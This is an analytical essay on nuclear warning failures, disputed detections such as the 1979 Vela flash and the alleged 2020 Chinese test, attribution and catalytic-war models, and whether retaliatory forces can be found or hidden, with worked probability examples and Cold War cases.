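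After June 1980, NORAD installed a display of its own outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test its lines. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before sending crews to their aircraft. In Schelling's terms, these changes reduced the chance of a false alarm ($B$) without much loss in the chance of detecting a real attack ($R$). But in 1985 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that false reports were still occurring.

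Frequent false alarms also make a missed attack more likely. Shulman complained of "complacency" about them, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled stray data so well could have recognised a real attack that followed it. If false alarms occurred in one period in 100 instead of one in 1,000, a warning during a crisis would indicate a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 91 per cent. Operators would be right to trust warnings less, and an attacker who knew this could try to hide a real launch among the false alarms.

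## What happens when the sides dispute what was detected, or cannot tell?

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 lasted only minutes, because officers could compare a faulty display with working sensors. Other signals have never been resolved so clearly. Governments may go on disagreeing about whether anything happened, who did it, what kind of weapon it was, or whether a silent sensor failed or was attacked.

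The record does not fit neatly with the idea that such doubts do more harm in public than in private, though that seems natural to expect. An open dispute makes it common knowledge that the two sides disagree, and leaders who have accused each other in public find it hard to back down. If the doubt stays private, both sides can carry on as if nothing had happened.

### Did anything happen?

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two flashes because the shock wave hides the fireball for a fraction of a second. The United States built its Vela satellites to look for this pattern. On 22 September 1979 two optical sensors on one of them recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or the Indian Ocean, as Wright and De Geer describe in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*.

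No government has admitted to a test, and American experts disagreed about whether one had happened. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a panel sponsored by the CIA thought a test was likely, while a larger White House panel thought it was unlikely. The White House panel, led by Jack Ruina of MIT, suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite, though *The Vela Incident* recounts that it did not rule out a nuclear explosion. In 1980 a senior intelligence official dismissed the panel's study as a "whitewash" influenced by "political considerations". *The VELA Incident* (Berman, 2019) also notes that the satellite was old. Berman was research director of the Naval Research Laboratory at the time of the incident, and the president's science adviser had called him in.

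Officials in Washington were unsure whether the flash was a nuclear explosion. At the National Security Council's request, a December memorandum by the US Director of Central Intelligence (1979) assumed that it was, and considered whether it was an accident, a secret Soviet test, a test by South Africa, Israel, India or Pakistan, or a joint test by South Africa and Israel. Doubt about who was responsible adds to doubt about the explosion itself. An official who was 70 per cent sure of a test, and 60 per cent sure of the culprit if there had been one, would be only 42 per cent sure that the suspected country had carried out a test.

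If some state did test a weapon, its leaders knew about the test but not what Washington knew. While the Americans kept their doubts private, those leaders had to allow for being exposed. Once the White House panel's view became public, they had less to worry about. Keeping the doubts private was therefore the better deterrent, but it also protected the American government from scrutiny. The CIA-sponsored panel's finding did not appear until 2016, so for decades outsiders could not weigh it against the official one.

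In February 2026 a much fainter signal led to a public dispute. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told an international conference that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. StratPost's *U.S. Says China Tested Nuke Week After Galwan Clash* quotes him as saying that China had used *decoupling*, which muffles a blast to weaken its seismic signal. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said the event occurred at 9.18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

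The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors from Vienna. Its head, Robert Floyd, said on 6 February that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Eleven days later, the CTBTO reported that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9.18 that day, 12 seconds apart and far below that threshold.

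Each side could use these findings. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement as a refutation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Washington could point out that something had shaken the ground at the minute Yeaw named. An independent check, CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, did not support the accusation. It reports no sign of a seismic event at the test site. The only sizeable earthquake that day was about 200 kilometres away and 10 kilometres deep, and it came more than an hour after the alleged test.

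Chinese leaders know whether China tested. If it did, the accusation has shown them roughly how much the Americans can detect. If it did not, they have to work out whether the Americans believe their own accusation. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, quotes Beijing's public answer that Washington was "fabricating a pretext for resuming nuclear testing". Immediately before making the accusation, DiNanno had mentioned President Trump's 2025 announcement about American testing, so the suspicion had some basis.

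This dispute has probably done harm, since each government can now cite the other's conduct as a reason to prepare tests. But it also led to the release of the CTBTO's data, which a private complaint might not have done. The test-ban treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, but only once it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

### Who did it?

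A missile usually has what William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, called "a return address", but a smuggled bomb or a cyberattack on a warning network often doesn't. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who may be unable to tell which of several rivals attacked.

At most one rival at a time gets a chance to attack. Rival $i$ gains $x_i$ from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses heavily from any attack. It wins back $y_i$ by retaliating against the guilty rival and loses a further $1-y_i$ by retaliating against an innocent one. Only rival $i$ knows its exact $x_i$, and only the defender knows its exact $y_i$.

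The defender does not observe the attack itself, only a signal $s$. Besides giving a false alarm, the signal can miss an attack altogether or point to the wrong rival, which Baliga and colleagues call misidentification. If $\beta_i(s)$ is the chance that $i$ is guilty given the signal, the defender retaliates when

$$y_i > 1-\beta_i(s).$$

Rival $i$ attacks when its gain exceeds the extra risk of retaliation that an attack brings:

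$$x_i > \sum_s \big[P(s\mid i)-P(s\mid 0)\big]\,\rho_i(s).$$

Here $P(s\mid i)$ is the chance of signal $s$ if $i$ attacks, $P(s\mid 0)$ is the chance of $s$ if nobody attacks, and $\rho_i(s)$ is the chance that the defender retaliates against $i$ after signal $s$.

One rival's aggression encourages the others. When it attacks more often, the defender becomes more inclined to blame it for any given attack and less inclined to blame the rest, which can then attack at less risk. In 2018, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence hacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea made good cover because it was already notorious for hacking. This feedback is limited, though, because if every rival doubled its attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one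 equilibrium.

In their example of detection backfiring, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, each with a chance to attack a third of the time. Iran gains 0.25 from punishing the right one and loses 0.75 from punishing the wrong one, so it needs to be 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. New sensors detect them all, but the attacks Iran would previously have missed appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

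| | Old sensors | New sensors |
|---|---|---|
| How an Israeli attack appears to Iran | Israeli 2/3, missed 1/3 | Israeli 2/3, Saudi 1/3 |
| How a Saudi attack appears to Iran | Israeli 1/3, Saudi 1/3, missed 1/3 | Same |
| When Iran retaliates | After either kind of signal | Never |
| How often Israel takes a chance to attack | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia takes a chance to attack | 50% | 100% |

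Under the old sensors, an attack that looks Saudi is always Saudi, and one that looks Israeli is Israeli 76 per cent of the time. Under the new ones, if nobody changed their behaviour, an attack that looks Saudi would be Saudi only 38 per cent of the time and Israeli 62 per cent. Iran is then not sure enough to retaliate against either country after an attack that looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia faces no retaliation and attacks at every chance. As a result, more of the attacks that look Israeli are Saudi, and Iran's confidence that those are Israeli falls from 76 to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating after them too, and Israel also attacks at every chance.

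If the newly detected attacks had looked Israeli instead, Iran would have retaliated after every Israeli attack, and Israel would have gained nothing from attacking even when it most wanted to. Better detection always helps if it comes with correct identification or doesn't affect identification, and fewer false alarms always help. A defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong state.

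Being able to identify some attacks with certainty can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, and can find it in a quarter of their attacks. When the code is missing, American officials are more likely to suspect a false alarm and less willing to retaliate. The chance of a North Korean attack rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

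These results depend on the attackers knowing how good the defender's information is. Baliga and colleagues note that a defender who improves its information in secret can only gain. In the North Korean example, secrecy would let the Americans retaliate with certainty after finding the code, while the attack rate stayed at 25 per cent. But sensors kept secret do not deter attacks, so a defender should advertise the sensors that identify culprits and hide those that only raise suspicion.

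The model fits nuclear retaliation only loosely. It assumes that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, which nuclear strategists have doubted for decades. It also weighs the benefit of retaliation against the harm of hitting an innocent state, and for nuclear weapons that harm is so large that $y_i$ would be close to zero. A government would then need to be almost certain of the culprit before retaliating, and a rival might escape punishment if there were even modest doubt about its guilt.

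An attacker could also use the confusion to make two other states fight. The Australian political scientist Arthur Lee Burns analysed this as *catalytic war* in 1959, and *A theory of catalytic war*, by the physicist Donald Kobe, followed in 1962. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and emerges unchanged. Strategists worried that a small nuclear power might secretly attack one superpower, which would blame the other and retaliate. Similarly, in Schelling's summary of Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, bombs from Cairo fall on Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia.

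American leaders would first be wrong about who attacked. Russian leaders would know that Russia hadn't, but they would have to guess whether American leaders knew it too. If they thought American leaders didn't, they would expect an attack and might strike first. American leaders who foresaw this would have another reason to fire. To set this off, the third party needs to create only one false first-order belief, the American one about who attacked.

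A sensible catalyst would imitate the state its victim already suspected. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to mimic aggressive rivals and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against the latter is especially convincing. By this reasoning, good American sensors for recognising Russian attacks would make Russia a better state to frame.

Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, explains why many scholars thought catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a war between nuclear powers, was unworkable. A small power whose plot was discovered could expect annihilation, and better warning systems and communications between the superpowers made such a plot less likely to succeed. Johnson argues that terrorists may care less about these risks, and that artificial intelligence could help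 them fake an attack without having a bomb, for example by feeding false data to warning systems. The argument relies on invented scenarios, so it shows what might happen but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

Schelling's answer to mischief was the same as to accidents: leaders whose forces are secure can wait for better evidence.

Two episodes show how governments have escaped such errors. In 1998, while Washington was preparing for possible military action over Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before investigators traced the attack to three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The mistake was private, and there was time to correct it. In 2016 a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister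 replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's Defence Ministry said the story was fictitious. Publicity spread the error and then ended it, because Israel could deny the threat in front of everyone.

### What kind of weapon is it?

Many missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Most discussion of this ambiguity concerns weapons already in flight, such as a conventional cruise missile mistaken for a nuclear one. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) argues that the ambiguity may be more dangerous before launch. It can last for weeks, which gives leaders time for responses they could not organise during a missile's flight. It also affects more states, because only the United States and Russia can order a nuclear response before incoming weapons explode. Finally, mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one can cause escalation only before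 launch, when a state might attack the weapon.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States made mistakes in both directions about which Soviet weapons in Cuba were nuclear. That summer the Soviet Union had shipped about eighty coastal defence cruise missiles with nuclear warheads to Cuba, as well as the longer-range ballistic missiles that caused the crisis. American intelligence spotted the cruise missiles but wrongly judged them all to be conventional. When the American military planned an invasion during the crisis, it seriously underestimated what the defenders could do to a landing force. American leaders also assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba were nuclear-armed.

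Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a successful invasion was worth 10 to Washington, one that met nuclear weapons was worth −100, and not invading was worth 0. Invading would then make sense if the chance of meeting nuclear weapons was below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Washington judged the cruise missiles to be conventional, so they added nothing to its estimate of that chance. Had it known they were nuclear, they might have been a strong reason not to invade, but because it didn't know, they could not deter it.

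The mistake could also have led Soviet leaders to misjudge American intentions. If they assumed that the Americans had recognised the warheads, they would have seen preparations for a landing as a sign that Washington was willing to fight a nuclear war, when it had only misread some photographs.

This is the clearest case against the claim that public dispute is worse. Nobody disputed the cruise missiles, publicly or privately, because American analysts were confidently wrong and the Soviet Union kept quiet. Even an angry argument about them would have made an invasion less likely.

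An ambiguous weapon also makes a poor signal. In 2017, during a crisis with North Korea, the United States flew B-1B bombers near the Korean peninsula to show resolve. The B-1B lost its nuclear role in 1994 and was later modified so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. North Korea nevertheless called one exercise a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", though it may have only pretended to believe this. Conversely, an opponent could mistake a nuclear signal for a conventional one, and the sender could then conclude that it is being ignored and send a stronger signal.

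During the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. That belief contributed to an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to start one. Neither alert led to further escalation.

Acton proposes that the United States, Russia and China tell each other, publicly or privately, which of their missiles and aircraft are nuclear, which are conventional and which can be either. He also suggests that they privately discuss any visible differences between nuclear and conventional weapons. Privacy makes sense for these discussions because details that help a rival recognise nuclear missiles would also help other states target them. Public statements can also cause problems. In 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Washington announced that it was sending "atomic-capable" B-29 bombers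 to Europe. The aircraft it sent could not carry atomic bombs, so Moscow might have decided that the threat was a bluff.

### Can the sensors still detect anything?

Satellites that detect nuclear missile launches also detect conventional ones, and their data help defenders intercept conventional missiles. Warning radars can also track targets in a conventional war. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has a military reason to destroy these sensors, as would an enemy about to launch a nuclear attack. Acton and others call this overlap of nuclear and conventional systems *entanglement*.

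In the earlier example of vulnerable forces, when both sides had good sensors, each needed to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking first. If only the United States lost its sensors, its threshold would fall to 48 per cent and Russia's to 67 per cent.

Meanwhile the loss itself is evidence of an attack. Suppose that American leaders in a crisis put the chance of a Russian first strike at 10 per cent, and expect nine such strikes in ten to begin by blinding them. Suppose also that if no strike were coming, they would expect to lose their sensors only one time in twenty, through a breakdown or some other cause. Losing them then raises the chance of a first strike to

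$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.05\times0.9}\approx 67\text{ per cent}.$$

A government that had needed 90 per cent certainty to act, and had only 10 per cent, now needs 48 per cent and has 67. If its forces were secure, it would still need 99 per cent and would wait.

Losing sensors would be much weaker evidence of a first strike if Americans expected any conventional war to include attacks on satellites. If they expected to lose their sensors in half of all wars without a nuclear strike, the loss would raise their estimate of the chance of a first strike only to about 17 per cent. The danger is that Russian commanders might blind a satellite for conventional reasons and wrongly assume that Washington would see it that way.

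A third party could cause the same confusion. But after Ukrainian drones attacked the Armavir radars, Russia did not respond as if American missiles were about to follow. It knew that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, had sent the drones, and it had other radars.

A weapon that could damage many satellites at once would be harder to interpret. In late November 2026 German media reported that Russia might put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit by the end of the year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) shows that some of the claims are much better established than others.

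| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon | The US Defense Intelligence Agency, publicly, in 2024 |
| Russia's activities in space are for "exclusively peaceful purposes", and the reports are propaganda | The Russian embassy in Berlin, publicly |
| Western intelligence services agree that Russia may deploy such a satellite this year | *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcasters WDR and NDR, citing intelligence |
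| The satellite, Sputnik-S, already exists and has been in storage near Moscow for several years | The same media |

American officials have said on the record that Russia is developing such a weapon, but the claim that deployment is close comes from unnamed intelligence sources, as Höller (2026) also notes in *Russia may launch nuke-laden satellite by year's end, German report warns*. The agreement among Western services is weaker evidence if they have shared the same information. According to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Sputnik-S is thought to be an operational version of Kosmos-2553, a satellite already in orbit that was meant to test how radiation affects satellites.

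A nuclear explosion in a low orbit would damage satellites of many countries, including Russia's. The main American warning satellites fly much higher and might survive. If they did, leaders would suddenly lose communications and satellite photographs, but the warning satellites would still show no launches, and each minute without one would make it less likely that a first strike was under way. If the warning satellites failed too, leaders would have only radars to warn them, which detect missiles later.

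It is hard to tell from the ground whether a satellite contains a warhead. If Russia launched Sputnik-S and kept denying its purpose, the dispute could last as long as the one over the Vela flash. Publicity before a launch has some value, because Moscow now knows that Western governments are watching, and other countries with satellites at risk can object too. It also makes a later admission more damaging, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

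After a sensor stops reporting, the case for private contact is stronger. The 1971 agreement on accidents gives Washington and Moscow a reason to raise the matter directly with each other. A president who has asked for an explanation over the hotline can accept a plausible one, but that is much harder after accusing Russia on television of starting a war.

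## What if the retaliatory forces themselves can be found?

Satellites, radars and fast computers can detect missiles after launch, which helps the side under attack and makes a first strike less rewarding. They can also find missiles before launch, which makes a first strike more rewarding because the attacker can destroy them and leave fewer to reply.

Let $\ell$ be the chance that a first strike would find and destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear forces, and average the earlier payoffs for secure and vulnerable forces accordingly. Striking first is then worth $F=-98+88\ell$, both striking at once is worth $W=-99+49\ell$, and being struck first still costs 100. The break-even belief becomes

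$$q^*=\frac{98-88\ell}{99-39\ell}.$$

| Chance that a first strike finds nearly everything | First-strike advantage | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 99% |
| 50% | 46 | 68% |
| 75% | 68 | 46% |
| 90% | 81 | 29% |
| 100% | 90 | 17% |

A government with an even chance of disarming its rival would wait unless it thought an attack was at least 68 per cent likely. In the earlier example, a week of crisis raised one side's estimate of the chance of attack to 30 per cent. That would justify a first strike only if the chance of finding nearly all of the rival's retaliatory forces were about 90 per cent or more.

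The table assumes that both sides are equally good at finding each other's forces. If the United States could find Russia's forces but not vice versa, the American threshold could fall as low as 17 per cent while Russia's stayed at 99. American submarines would survive whatever Russia did, so firing first would gain Russia only two points. These payoffs alone therefore do not support the worry that a country will "use or lose" its missiles.

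A frightened government would try to make its forces harder to catch. Austin Long and Brendan Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, expect it to scatter its missiles, raise their readiness or let local commanders decide whether to fire. It could also rely more on launch on warning. All of these make a mistaken launch more likely, and Washington would now be willing to act on a 17 per cent suspicion.

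### The hunters' case

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is eroding both traditional ways of protecting nuclear forces, armour and concealment. Silos have not been secret since 1960, when American satellites began photographing the whole Soviet Union, so they have had to rely on concrete for protection. Lieber and Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about 90 per cent now. With one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos, the old missiles would have left 182 standing and the new ones 20. A second warhead for each silo would cut the 20 to 2, if the misses are unrelated.

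The best evidence on whether moving forces can be found comes from the Cold War. Sound slows down as seawater gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. It bends towards the layer where it travels slowest and can cross hundreds of miles there without fading much, so the United States laid hydrophones to listen for Soviet submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten American cities. The hydrophones told American attack submarines roughly where to look, and some then followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. They stayed so close that they collided with the submarines they were following at least three times in 1970. Lieber and Press say that during some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

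In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines whose missiles could reach America from Soviet home waters. Those waters were too shallow for submarine noise to carry over long distances, and the Soviet fleet could guard them. American submarines could still detect a Soviet submarine as it left port, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled being able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

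Less is publicly known about finding mobile missiles. A launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, and their radio traffic can reveal their location. In July 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet force. Nobody outside the government knows whether it succeeded, and censors have blacked out the history's two pages on the agency's contribution.

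Even full success by the American standard might not have been enough, because it would have left at least 25 per cent of mobile launchers, and Soviet planners, in the document mentioned earlier, counted on only about 15 per cent surviving.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without one confirmed kill. Sceptics usually cite this to argue that mobile missiles are hard to find, but Long and Green think it is a poor guide. American intelligence had hardly studied the Scud force before the war, and Scud crews communicated by landline and courier, which would be a slow way to control nuclear weapons. The pilots were also cautious and carried conventional bombs. Nuclear warheads would not remove the difficulty, however. During a missile's 30-minute flight, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres, so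 it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would have to keep watching it and redirect the missile, or know the few roads that can bear a 100-tonne vehicle.

Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes newer surveillance tools, including long-endurance drones, ground sensors that pick up the vibration of passing vehicles, and radar satellites that track moving targets. The volume of data used to be a problem, but Press says artificial intelligence now helps pick out launchers and submarines from the background. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that machine learning could help, but point out that a disarming strike requires knowing the positions of all the targets in real time.

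### The hiders' reply

Hiders get new tools as well as hunters, so better sensors alone do not show that the hunters are gaining. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Background noise, jamming and decoys limit what any algorithm can extract, and a hunter has to succeed at every step, from searching to tracking, throughout a long crisis. Submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither has heard the other. The collisions of 1970 happened because one submarine was trailing the other.

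Stefanick also says the home side has an advantage. Russia and China can install new sensors and mines in their own waters more easily than the United States can install them there. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need them for many other jobs.

A larger submarine fleet is also harder to trail in full. If a navy had a 95 per cent chance of trailing any one submarine, its chance of trailing all of ten would be only 60 per cent, assuming that each trail succeeds or fails independently. That assumption would not hold after a technical breakthrough, because whatever exposed one submarine would probably expose its sister ships.

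In *The Role of Nuclear Weapons in the U.S.-Russian Relationship*, Colby (2016) called the ability to destroy or disable Russia's whole retaliatory force "a distant mirage", because a single surviving warhead could devastate a city and Russia has hundreds. He wrote this long before leading the Pentagon's present review.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Press thinks a country can still build a force that will survive by mixing different kinds of weapons. Long and Green take no position on whether an American strike would ever have worked, but they establish that experts who called submarines untrackable were wrong for years. Claims about present-day tracking are harder to judge because the evidence is secret. Those who think forces can stay hidden have the better argument about Russia, since an attacker that missed a tenth of its large arsenal would face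 catastrophe. They may already have the weaker argument about a country with a few dozen missiles.

### Exposed and calm, safe and afraid

In the three-state example at the start, Russian leaders at least knew whether their own forces would survive, but Soviet leaders often did not. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly", meaning that a breakthrough in detecting them can turn a country's safest weapons into its most exposed without any visible sign.

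Soviet leaders who did not know that the United States was following their submarines had no reason to be nervous about it. The secret tracking changed only American incentives. Unlike secret launch detection, it gave the United States more to gain from attacking. The United States did not attack, perhaps because by then the Soviet Union also had many missiles in hardened silos.

Russia today may be in the opposite position. Colby judged in 2016 that Russia could certainly retaliate but feared it could not. He thought some of its complaints were bargaining, but Russia had also spent fifteen years buying mobile missiles and quieter submarines, and had reportedly sent its submarines to sea more often. The spending is better evidence of fear than the complaints, because a government that only wanted to embarrass Washington would not need to spend so much.

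The doubt can matter even if it is mistaken. Suppose Russian leaders see a 10 per cent chance that the United States can secretly find nearly all their forces. In a crisis, they also think that American leaders put the chance of a Russian attack at 30 per cent. An American government with the secret ability would strike, because 30 per cent exceeds its threshold of 17 per cent, and one without it would wait. Russian leaders must therefore expect an American attack with a probability of 10 per cent, even if the United States can find almost nothing. That is far below their own threshold for an all-out attack, but Colby worries that they would prepare their forces for quicker use, or use a few nuclear weapons early in a conventional war to try to end it.

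Machine analysis may increase this kind of doubt whether or not it works. Press notes that even analysts who think artificial intelligence could be as good at deceiving sensors as at interpreting their data concede that commanders will feel less sure of their own forces. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the governments most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

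### Reveal or conceal

Washington could try to reassure Moscow by saying that it cannot find Russian submarines. But it would say the same thing if it could find them, because it might lose that ability by admitting to it. Colby lists this need for secrecy among the reasons American reassurance has failed.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long compare secret military capabilities to the device in *Dr. Strangelove*. Announcing the film's machine would not have made it less effective, but announcing a method for tracking submarines might. Keeping the method secret preserves it for war but deters nobody. The other side may not believe a claim made without proof, and proof would help it find a countermeasure. For example, an American submarine could switch on its sonar right beside a Russian one. This would immediately convince the Russian crew, but it would also give Russian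 engineers a good reason to build quieter submarines.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary would struggle to counter it. Their Cold War examples fit this argument fairly well.

| American capability | Could Moscow counter it? | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking missile submarines, 1960s | Yes, with quieter submarines | Concealed it, until a spy ring told Moscow |
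| CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to disrupt Soviet military communications, early 1980s | Probably, and fairly easily | Concealed it |
| Listening to Soviet air-defence radio, 1983 | Only slowly and at some expense | Revealed it, to expose Soviet lies about the Korean airliner |
| Stealth aircraft, 1980s | Perhaps, if it learned how they worked | Let Moscow see that they worked and apparently spread false details about how |

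After the spy ring reported the tracking, the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. The foreword to Cote's history of Cold War submarine hunting dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. Common knowledge that submarines can be found may therefore not last, because a side that learns its submarines can be found has a strong reason to make them harder to find.

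The United States was less secretive about its intentions toward Soviet missile submarines than about its ability to find them. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst reading American statements since 1970 would infer that the submarines were targets. Soviet leaders could see that the Americans wanted to sink their submarines, but they did not know how many the Americans could find. Hiding this ability may have kept Soviet leaders calmer than demonstrating it would have, but it also meant that they could never be sure their submarines were safe.

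Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that people who cannot practise openly with a secret weapon may use it badly, so concealment can also make forces less effective. He regrets that Green and Long do not say what Washington should now reveal about hunting submarines. In 2016 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work publicly described the Pentagon's general policy of revealing some capabilities to deter rivals and concealing others for war. Rivals therefore know that hidden capabilities exist but have to guess what they are.

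### Should a government admit that it is vulnerable?

Neither superpower ever fully accepted mutual vulnerability during the Cold War. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, used archival evidence to trace how each government judged the nuclear balance. By the early to mid-1960s both had the technical means for lasting mutual vulnerability, but neither government ever reached a steady consensus that it would last. Both kept trying to escape it with new weapons and plans.

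Their public statements were often more accepting of mutual vulnerability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited each side's missile defences, which left both open to retaliation. In November 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Four months earlier, Reagan had secretly ordered the programme to destroy mobile missiles. The order and the declaration are compatible if the aim was to limit the damage in a war that nobody would win, but Moscow would have learned much more about American planning from the order.

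When Milne wrote, American policy promised "strategic stability" with China but had not officially accepted or rejected mutual vulnerability. Milne's interviews with experts and former officials suggested that both sides believed mutual vulnerability existed but doubted it would last. Milne's calculations partly explain the doubt. A war would do extraordinary damage to both countries, but the United States had so many more weapons that it might still reduce its losses under some conditions. China has since greatly expanded its arsenal, so the United States has less reason to hope that it could.

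Missile defence has reopened the argument. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a missile shield, now known as Golden Dome, against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Its most disputed part is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) explains.

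A missile shield that stops only some warheads can still look like preparation for a first strike. Suppose it can stop 50. If Russia fired 1,500 warheads, 1,450 would get through and the shield would hardly matter. If an American attack had left Russia with only 60, 10 would get through. Press describes this as using defences to "mop up" survivors. In the payoff table, the shield raises $F$ much more than $S$, so it lowers the break-even belief of the side that owns it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model predicted this effect for most missile defences. If 500 Russian warheads survived, 450 would still get through, so the shield matters most in combination with better ways of finding missiles on the ground.

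The current plan is narrower than the order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would protect against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. That stage might even be stabilizing, because leaders who expect to survive a surprise attack have less reason to fire early. A second stage, due by 2035, would use more advanced technology. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty.

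Rivals can't be sure which version of the shield they will face. Flight tests of the space interceptors will not begin until 2027. In November 2026, DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that work was continuing with money already committed. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, reported doubts that the programme would survive a change of president. Russia and China need many years to build submarines and missiles, so they may plan for the larger shield anyway.

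Russian and Chinese objections to Golden Dome are a mixture of fear and propaganda. In a joint statement in May 2025, Moscow and Beijing said that Washington was trying to undermine their ability to retaliate (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A Harvard professor who has spent decades in talks with Russian and Chinese nuclear experts writes in Asia Times that the worry is real and widespread in both countries. But CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* points out that both had been expanding their nuclear and missile forces for years before the programme existed.

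*Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the strongest recent case for refusing vulnerability. It argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies when there are three comparable nuclear powers, because any two together could gain the upper hand in a first strike against the third. Lieber and Press add that restraint would achieve little. The sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also the basis of modern conventional power, so the United States will keep improving them whatever it says about vulnerability. The United States has also promised to defend its allies, who might doubt that promise if it declared itself vulnerable.

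Peters's argument works better for silos than for submarines. Two allies together have more warheads to fire at targets they can see. Extra warheads do not help them find submarines, although two navies can search more ocean than one. Russia and China could also each apply the same reasoning to the other two powers, and if all three did, none would be safer.

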